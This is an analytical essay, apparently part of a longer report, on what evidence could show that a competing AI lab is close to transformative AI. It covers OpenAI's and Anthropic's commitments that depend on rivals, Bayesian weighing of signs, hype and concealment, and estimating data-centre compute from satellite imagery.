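# What evidence could show that a competing lab is close to transformative AI

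## Promises that depend on a rival's progress

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have made promises whose terms depend on their competitors. A company may promise to stop competing if a careful rival gets close to a certain milestone, or to hold a model back as long as nobody else is about to build one like it. To keep such a promise, the company has to judge another company's progress, and often its caution, mostly from outside.

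The best-known example is OpenAI's 2018 Charter. In it, OpenAI said it feared a late-stage race that left no time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI "before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The related term "transformative AI" covers any AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI in OpenAI's sense would very probably be transformative, but AI could also transform society without meeting OpenAI's definition, for example by automating scientific research and little else.

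A stand-down commitment is a promise to stop competing, or to slow down, if a stated condition about a rival is met. OpenAI's is unusually strong because the company promised both to stop competing with the rival and to help it.

### What OpenAI would have to establish

Before acting on the clause, OpenAI would have to judge that the rival is value-aligned. It left that term undefined, but presumably it means that the people in charge want AGI to benefit everyone and not only themselves. OpenAI would also have to judge that the rival is safety-conscious, which is a separate condition because people with good aims can be careless. The rival must also come close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

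The example trigger is a forecast, and nobody can observe a 50 percent chance by inspecting a laboratory. Two honest people with the same facts about a rival could estimate the chance at 30 percent and 70 percent, and only the second would conclude that the clause applies.

The requirements also stack up. Suppose OpenAI's leaders were 80 percent sure of each of the four, and suppose for simplicity that the four are independent. The chance that all of them hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. They could think each finding quite likely and still conclude, sincerely, that the clause probably did not apply. (Independence is surely wrong in practice. Good aims and careful habits probably go together, which raises the figure, while careful labs may be slower, which lowers it.)

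The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. They could mean that the rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI comes close, or before OpenAI actually builds it. The two readings have the same result when one project is far ahead. When two labs are about equally close, neither ever has to stop competing under the first reading, but each might have to help the other under the second.

OpenAI seems to have neither withdrawn nor renewed the clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, set out five principles for the company, and the promise to stop and assist is not among them. The closest he comes is saying that he expects OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts", governments and international agencies until they have solved serious safety problems. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared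 this text with the Charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion may be premature, because the Charter page still carried the clause in August 2026. But Altman is presumably not planning around the promise, since he left it out when restating the company's principles even though it is the most demanding one OpenAI has made.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

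Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also made promises that depend on what rivals do. They appear in "Commitments Related to Competitors", an appendix to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 of the policy, the one described here, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

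GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, from the original policy through version 2.2, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That promise was about Anthropic's own models, whatever other developers did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others press on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Karnofsky's personal commentary on the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. The policy therefore already depended on rivals before the appendix made that dependence explicit and set its terms.

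Those terms cover three situations. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it can. In the third, a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

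A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The label also applies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one year, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 and conceded in the change log that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The test is hard for Anthropic to apply even with full access to its own models, staff and records, and the first two commitments require Anthropic to apply it to competitors as well.

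Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often know too little to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and that it will then have to rely on its best judgement. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

Suppose a single rival is about to build a highly capable model, and Anthropic either knows that the rival's safeguards are poor or cannot tell. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply, because it is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Yet OpenAI's Charter was written to prevent roughly this kind of race.

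In that situation, the policy requires Anthropic to explain its decision. Anthropic may go ahead partly on the grounds that its own systems add relatively little to dangers that other companies' systems create anyway, an argument based on marginal risk. If it does so while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, its published Risk Report must include what the policy calls a competitive landscape analysis, which covers what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models, and its safeguards, compare with those of relevant competitors. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the report by themselves. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also explicitly approve it.

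These are real procedural hurdles, and they open the reasoning to criticism from other people. But the standard is "what we know", with no minimum, so a thin analysis would meet it if Anthropic knew little.

### OpenAI's permission to adjust

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework matches safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In contrast to OpenAI's first statement about rivals, the April 2025 version of the framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

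It is unclear whether the clause permitting adjustments will survive OpenAI's rewrite of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite had begun and that an upcoming model, Astra, was close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The old framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI placed Astra at that threshold in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 version.

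The clause in the Preparedness Framework differs from the other promises in what it requires when a company cannot tell how close its rival is or what it has released. Under the Charter, OpenAI would owe nothing, because nobody would have shown that the rival is close and careful. Anthropic would also owe nothing under its first two scenarios, which require clear or strong evidence. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards where they are unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. A company that wanted its promise to bind even when it knew little about its rival would likewise make the stricter rule the default and require evidence to relax it.

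### From promising alone to promising together

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on ways, both technical and institutional, to control the speed of AI development at all the leading labs.

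The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

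The letter deliberately makes no commitment. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asks no company to slow down now. The letter is useful for the problem it identifies, which Axios described as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. Experts told Nolan that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The people who signed probably doubted that one-sided promises were enough.

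In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in September. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which a company can take alone. Amodei wrote that the second needs industry-wide coordination, and that some useful forms of it are legally difficult without government support.

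On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined possible legislation, including "speed limits" meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He also announced several steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei considers this a long delay in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced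 models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait close to worthless. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would come between the take-off of self-improvement and the dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to twelve weeks, which does look small if the danger is as great as Amodei says.

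Amodei proposes a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for the law, a contrast that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes from a Reuters report. The legal wait would also bind Anthropic's US competitors. Amodei therefore favours a wait four to six times as long when rivals must observe it as when they need not. Part of the gap may reflect the caution of a first experiment, but some of it is probably there because Anthropic can't count on its rivals to wait too.

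OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits on development, with perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI offered a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

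Most of this is still only proposed. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

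Under its Charter, OpenAI has to work out how close a rival is to AGI, and the rival has no duty to help. If labs instead agreed to a shared limit, each would need to know only whether the others were keeping to it. This is a narrower question, and the others would have agreed to be checked, but each lab would still have to judge work that its rivals keep private.

### Why such a promise may bind very little

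All this suggests an argument against relying on stand-down commitments. It has four steps.

1. The promise binds a lab only if the lab can recognise that the condition holds.
2. Recognising it takes evidence about a rival's private work, such as models it has not released, training runs in progress, and what its managers do with bad test results.
3. The lab that does the judging gains by finding the condition unmet.
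4. So without evidence from outside, the promise binds the lab very little.

Step 1 is too strong. People often act on conditions they are unsure of, and a lab could decide to stand down at, say, a 40 percent chance that the condition holds. The Charter's own example is stated as a probability. But the lab would still need some basis for putting the chance at 40 percent rather than 10. A weaker version of the step seems right, in which the promise binds the lab to the extent that the lab can tell from the evidence whether the condition holds.

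Step 2 is an empirical claim and could be partly false. Labs leave public evidence when they buy chips, release models, and hire or lose people. If that evidence tracked private progress closely enough, a lab could judge how far along its rival is without seeing the rival's internal work.

The incentive in step 3 is real, but it can favor different conclusions about the same rival. Under the Charter, OpenAI avoids a painful duty by deciding that its rival is far from AGI, or careless. Under the first of Anthropic's scenarios, the company escapes the duty to delay by deciding that a rival is close behind. The Preparedness Framework clause is a permission, so OpenAI benefits from judging a rival reckless, which is the clause's condition. A critic looking for motivated reasoning should therefore check first which finding would have gone against the lab's interests.

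Labs do not always follow this incentive. Anthropic delayed for six weeks although no rival or regulator forced it to, and Amodei says the delay was expensive. This is some evidence that a lab will accept losses for the sake of caution. It is weaker evidence that a lab would keep a commitment to stand down, because Anthropic chose when and how long to delay, and did not have to establish anything about a competitor first.

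A vague promise can still be useful when no one can enforce it, because it tells employees what to expect of their managers and gives outsiders a text to quote back. Eight years after OpenAI wrote the Charter, Desmarais could compare the new principles with it and show readers what was missing. Under the policy described above, Anthropic must show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so knowledgeable people would see a weak competitive landscape analysis. Hiring may matter too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

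The argument that employees and journalists can hold a lab to its promise is strongest when the facts lie inside that lab. Employees can see whether their own company skipped a test or shortened a waiting period. They usually know little more about a rival than their managers do, and journalists know less. Telling OpenAI that it promised to stop competing won't embarrass anyone there until someone can show that the rival project is both careful and close to transformative AI.

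## What "close" means and what counts as evidence of it

People who call a rival "close" may mean that it is close to building transformative AI or that it is close behind their own lab. From here on, "closeness" means how far a lab is from a fixed level of capability, in time or in probability. "Lead" means how far one lab is ahead of another, regardless of how far either is from that level.

Suppose Lab A is a year ahead of every competitor, but the threshold is thirty years away. Despite its lead, Lab A is not close, so a competitor with a promise like OpenAI's would have no reason to stop competing with it. Now suppose that Labs B and C are level with each other and each is four months from the threshold. Both are extremely close even though neither has a lead, and they are in the kind of late-stage race that OpenAI said it feared.

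The existing promises differ in how much they depend on closeness and on lead. OpenAI's Charter clause is mainly about closeness, though the words "before we do" also make it partly about lead. Anthropic's promise to delay when no competitor will soon match its model is mainly about lead.

One lab's lead over another is easier to measure than its closeness to transformative AI, at least in principle, because one can give both labs' models the same tasks and compare the results. Even so, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists how to measure the US lead in AI as an open question. Judging closeness requires a forecast, because nobody has a transformative AI to compare current models with.

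A lab can estimate how far a rival is from AGI by subtracting the rival's lead from its own distance. If it thinks it is three years from AGI and six months behind the rival, then it should put the rival about two and a half years away. Lab leaders may well reason like this, since they know their own position best. But any error in the lab's estimate of its own distance carries over to its estimate of the rival's. If the three years could be anything from one to ten, the rival's distance could be anything from six months to nine and a half years, and measuring the lead more precisely would not narrow that range.

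Competing labs can be close to each other while all of them are decades from transformative AI. Confusing these two meanings of "close" can be dangerous. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a government might run such a project, leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race, or misjudge how close the race is, may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

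### Close to what?

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI by its effects, whereas OpenAI defined AGI by what a system can do.

Karnofsky thought that the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

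- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

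Karnofsky thinks that anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but that neither strictly implies the other. His colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

Suppose a lab builds a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work but costs $3,000 an hour to run, so only the lab's own staff use it. The system is AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which sets no limit on cost. It fails Karnofsky's test for jobs and wages, which requires costs in the same range as human pay. It has not yet changed society, though it might in five years, once somebody makes it cheaper. Until then, nobody can confirm that it meets the rough definition.

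Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products, and later still it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long, as when American manufacturing got its sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues warn against expecting the same delay with AI, since software spreads almost instantly through the cloud and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Very capable systems might also speed up their own deployment.

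The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year difference reflects the time it takes to deploy a technology, but some of it probably comes from how the survey worded the questions.

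For a stand-down commitment, "close to transformative AI" is best read as close to having a system that *could* transform society, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Once society has visibly changed, the race is over and a promise to stop competing can prevent little.

OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify which tasks count as economically valuable work or how much of it is "most", so it is unclear whether AGI would need to do physical jobs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues against using AGI as a threshold. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, it argues, so there is no clear point at which they become AGI, and a system could threaten national security even if it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. The paper recommends watching instead for sophisticated cyberattack skills, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

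This makes a rival easier to judge because evaluators can test each of these separately. But a lab may be past the threshold in cyberattack and far from it in AI research, and then there is no single answer to whether it is close. Autonomous AI research probably deserves the most weight in a stand-down decision, since a lab that had it could make the remaining progress much faster.

### Whose forecast, and of what?

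OpenAI's example of when its clause might apply, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, sounds precise. But OpenAI did not say whose estimate counts. It could be the estimate of OpenAI's own leaders, of the rival's leaders, or of outside forecasters, and these differ enormously. Against the survey's median of 2047, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of about 2033 in early 2026, for a version of AGI that is easier to reach than most. Some leaders of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of the day, expected AGI within one to four years. (The survey is old by the standards of this field, and researchers would probably give earlier dates now.)

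A median date is the date by which a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of success. The Charter's trigger instead depends on the probability of success within the next two years. If the median is exactly two years away, that probability is 50 percent. For any other median, it depends on how spread out the forecast is. For example, two forecasters could both have a median of five years. One is sure that AGI will take between four and six years, and so sees practically no chance of it in the next two. The other thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived already, and so sees a 24 percent chance of it in the next two.

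Under that second assumption, the chance of success within two years is 1 − 0.5^(2/m), where m is the number of years to the median date. Applied to the forecasts above, and treating the lab leaders' dates as medians, it gives the following:

| Median date | Roughly whose forecast | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | the most bullish lab leaders | 75% |
| 2 years away | (the trigger itself) | 50% |
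| 4 years away | more cautious lab leaders | 29% |
| 7 years away | Metaculus, early 2026 | 18% |
| 21 years away | the 2023 survey, seen from 2026 | 6% |

The assumption is crude, and anyone who expects progress to speed up should give a lower chance than the table does in the rows below the trigger. But even lab leaders, who mostly agree that AGI is near, fall on both sides of the line.

Another mismatch, which may matter more, is that public forecasts are usually about when *anyone* will build AGI, whereas the Charter clause is about one particular project. Suppose there are three equally capable labs and a 50 percent chance that at least one of them succeeds within two years. Each lab's chance is about 21 percent if their chances are independent, but 50 percent if they will all succeed or fail together because they rely on the same ideas and hardware. The real figure is presumably in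 between, so the chance for the field as a whole could reach the trigger before the chance for any single project does.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have surrendered

The March 2026 blog post *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, summarised by the aggregator daily.dev, argued that OpenAI technically met the triggering condition in its Charter and should stop competing. Its main premises were that Altman's predicted time to AGI had shortened to roughly two years and that OpenAI's best GPT models ranked below Anthropic's and Google's on leaderboards at the time.

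Altman's timeline is about how close a lab is to AGI, although it is not clear which lab, while the leaderboard is about one lab's lead over another. Together they make a better argument than either does alone, because they allow the subtraction described earlier. If OpenAI is two years from AGI and Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, then Anthropic is less than two years from AGI, and its chance of reaching AGI within two years is better than even.

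This works only if Altman's "two years" is a median estimate for OpenAI in particular. He might instead mean the single most likely date, which often falls before the median because forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates. He might also mean a target, or he might be talking about the whole field. If he means the whole field, the example of the three labs applies and no particular rival has to be at the trigger.

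The leaderboard also has to measure progress towards AGI, and it does that badly. It ranks models that companies have released, on whatever tasks the testers chose, and the order changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues recount that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model, and each briefly held top positions on capability benchmarks before the next overtook it. If rank alone decided who had to stand down, the answer would have changed three times in 25 days.

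Neither premise provides evidence that Anthropic or Google is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the clause does not apply without it. The clause would also be hard to follow in practice, because two rivals ranked above OpenAI and they compete with each other. OpenAI could stop competing with both, but if it then helped both, it would be helping each against the other.

So the argument falls well short of establishing its conclusion, but it does limit what Altman can consistently say. If he tells the public that OpenAI is about two years from AGI, he can't also say that no rival is anywhere near it, unless he thinks OpenAI has a large lead. He would have to dispute the rivals' position or their carefulness, and people could fairly ask him for evidence on either.

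### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

A leaderboard result, a rumour or a sudden change in what a lab publishes is still some evidence about whether a rival is close. The standard way to weigh such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the rival is close than if it is not. The numbers in the examples that follow are invented.

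Suppose a lab starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is close. In odds, that is 1:19. The lab then notices that the rival has abruptly stopped publishing on some topic. If labs that are close do this 40 percent of the time and other labs do it 10 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4. Next the lab hears that several of the rival's senior researchers have turned down unusually generous offers to leave. If that happens 60 percent of the time at labs that are close and 20 percent of the time elsewhere, the ratio is 3. When the two signs are independent, the lab multiplies:

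1:19 × 4 × 3 = 12:19

Odds of 12:19 are a probability of 12/31, or about 39 percent. Two fairly modest signs have raised the estimate a lot, but not past one half, which would take a combined ratio above 19. One more independent sign with a ratio of 1.6 would be just enough, since 12 × 1.6 is 19.2.

Now suppose both pieces of news came from the same former employee, who might be mistaken or have a grudge. If the second adds nothing to the first, only the stronger one counts, and the odds are 4:19, a probability of about 17 percent. In practice, the second often adds a little.

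Double counting can badly distort an estimate. Suppose an analyst starts at 5 percent and reads a rumour with a likelihood ratio of 3. Counting the rumour once raises the estimate to 14 percent, but counting it three times because it appeared in three newspapers gives a combined ratio of 27 and raises the estimate to 59 percent.

A sign can be typical of labs that are close and still be nearly worthless as evidence. If 95 percent of close labs are hiring aggressively, but 90 percent of other labs are too, the ratio is barely above 1. The absence of a sign may also mean little. If the rival in the example had *not* stopped publishing, the ratio would have been 60/90, and the estimate would have fallen only from 5 percent to about 3.4 percent.

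The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. With the same combined ratio of 12, a lab that starts at 1 percent ends at 11 percent, and a lab that starts at 20 percent ends at 75 percent. The two labs could agree about every sign and still disagree about whether to stand down. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A lab that wrote down its starting odds and ratios before the evidence came in would at least find it harder to adjust them afterwards to suit itself.

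In practice, one half of each ratio is much easier to estimate than the other. Labs have spent many years far from AGI, so an analyst can look up how often a given sign appeared when no lab was close. But nobody has watched a lab reach AGI, so the analyst has to guess how often the sign appears at labs that are close. The history of false alarms can therefore show that a sign is weak, but it isn't enough to show that a sign is strong.

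### Signals and indices

The calculation also assumes that the rival is not trying to influence the result. Scholars of international politics have long studied this problem, because states constantly try to shape what other states believe about them. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), an actor can send signals easily, whereas indices are too hard to fake or too integral to what the actor is.

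A chief executive's statement that AGI is near is a signal, because anybody can make it. A large and steady flow of electricity into a data centre is closer to an index. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo's study of how states judge their adversaries, gives the usual reason for ignoring acts that require no sacrifice, which is that actors with good and with bad intentions could equally take them. Such acts have a likelihood ratio of 1. A hard-to-fake sign is an observation that a lab could not easily produce, or hide, in order to mislead, and its ratio can be much higher.

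An expensive act can be poor evidence that a lab is close to transformative AI. A company is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a data centre just to fool its competitors, but it may do so because it wrongly believes it is close to AGI, or only because it wants to sell a lot of chatbot subscriptions.

Whether something counts as an index also depends on the observer's theory. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of unrest inside a hostile state. Observers will take it as a sign of coming aggression, and one that the state is unlikely to fake, only if they think leaders start wars to distract their own people. Likewise, a rival's stock of chips is an index of its progress only to people who think progress depends mainly on computing power.

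Jervis recognised, as Snyder points out, that rivals can manipulate indices too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes "natural" signals, which organisations give off in the course of their ordinary work, from artificial ones such as agreeing to an audit. Natural signals are valuable partly because nobody is managing them. If it became known that OpenAI would stand down once a rival's hiring followed a certain pattern, that rival would have a reason to manage how its hiring looked.

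Most of this literature is about intentions. The 2023 brief on AI by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is about how policymakers can credibly reveal and assess intentions when private companies lead much of the innovation. For a stand-down commitment, intentions help show whether a rival is value-aligned, but closeness is mostly a question of capability. A lab can prove that it has a capability by using it in front of witnesses, under conditions that rule out human help. It can't prove as convincingly that it lacks one, because a system or its owner can always hold back. Strong evidence that a rival is far away will therefore usually be harder to get than strong evidence that it is close.

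People also don't necessarily focus on the best evidence they have. Yarhi-Milo studied British judgements of Nazi Germany and American judgements of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The cases best fitted the view that leaders give great weight to vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, even when the other side gives up nothing by providing it. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military hardware, which they were used to counting. If labs are similar, a chief executive who has had a long talk with a rival may trust their impression of that rival more than a table of chip purchases, though the impression is far easier to fake.

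### Hype and concealment

Labs have reasons both to overstate and to understate how close they are. A company that seems to be on the verge of AGI can raise money and recruit more easily. Seeming close can also be politically useful. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), companies such as OpenAI have argued against particular regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, because they would hurt the United States in an AGI race with China. That argument is more persuasive if AGI is near.

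Lab leaders may be sincere when they say that AGI is coming soon, since people who believe it are presumably more likely to start AI companies. But their statements are weak evidence if they would say much the same thing with AGI ten years away. Outside forecasts only partly solve this problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may try to move prices on prediction markets, and that markets on distant events are especially easy to move because few people trade on them.

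Concealment protects a lab from rivals who would copy its methods or speed up in response, and from regulators who might step in. Labs can also have good reasons for it. OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research. Sarma and colleagues think labs may be reluctant to develop or share measures of how far AI has automated their own research, because they fear competitors, regulators and bad publicity. They add that outsiders could try to infer this from indirect signs, but far less reliably.

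Hype and concealment generally won't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of evidence. Hype mostly affects broad claims about the future, while concealment mostly affects specific facts, such as what a lab's best unreleased model can do. For example, a lab can easily announce that AGI is near while declining to give details.

Hype and concealment can greatly weaken this evidence, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose first that labs are candid. Of those that are close, 60 percent say so and 50 percent publish a striking new method. Of the rest, 10 percent say they are close and 10 percent publish such a method. The likelihood ratios are 6 and 5, so an observer who sees both signs and treats them as independent raises the probability that a lab is close from 5 percent to 61 percent. Now suppose that, because of hype, 90 percent of the close labs and 75 percent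 of the others say they are close, and that, because of concealment, only 15 percent of the close labs publish the method, while the figure for the others stays at 10 percent. The ratios fall to 1.2 and 1.5, and the same two signs raise the probability from 5 percent to only about 9 percent.

Statements that go against a lab's interests are more credible. If a company that is trying to raise money admits that its newest model is a disappointment, its competitors should probably believe it. Admissions of danger are harder to interpret because they can also serve the lab's interests. When OpenAI placed its Astra model at its own critical threshold for cyber capabilities, it gave regulators and the public a reason to demand stronger safeguards, which makes the claim more credible, but it also told customers and investors that Astra was exceptionally capable.

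## Chips, power and money

A rival's inputs come closer than any other evidence about it to being indices in Jervis's sense. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the people who make, house, power and cool them leave records. Chipmakers report their sales to shareholders, builders apply for permits, and anyone who buys a satellite image can see the building. A lab can't hide a site that uses as much electricity as a small city just by asking its staff not to talk about it, as it can with an algorithm.

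The largest AI data centres take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to *AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Rivals can therefore often see a big increase in a lab's computing power coming a year or more before the lab can use it.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate computing capacity from a photograph of a roof. They find sites through news reports, company announcements and permits, or by scanning satellite images for freshly cleared land. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Because diesel generators pollute the air, data centres normally need an air quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of the generators.

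The next step is to estimate power. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much the computers can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

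Then they convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the servers and networking around it. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, this is about 1,450 watts by the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 145 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying a few months before the site opened. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed to get operations per second, then convert the result to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed.

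Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors are larger, as when its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for its size. Independent sources help catch such errors. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

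In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one of its three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with 286 megawatts of IT power. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that three of the four were running. From Huawei's chip sales, they inferred that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each about three quarters as fast as an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Together these chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

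The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 percent of its capacity. Horinger therefore looks much smaller across that range, although the 7 percent figure is rough.

Outsiders can also mistake a building's capacity for what it currently holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) put the site's current IT power at only 170 megawatts, because the fourth building had not opened and the racks in the area were reportedly about 76 percent full.

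### From chips to a training run

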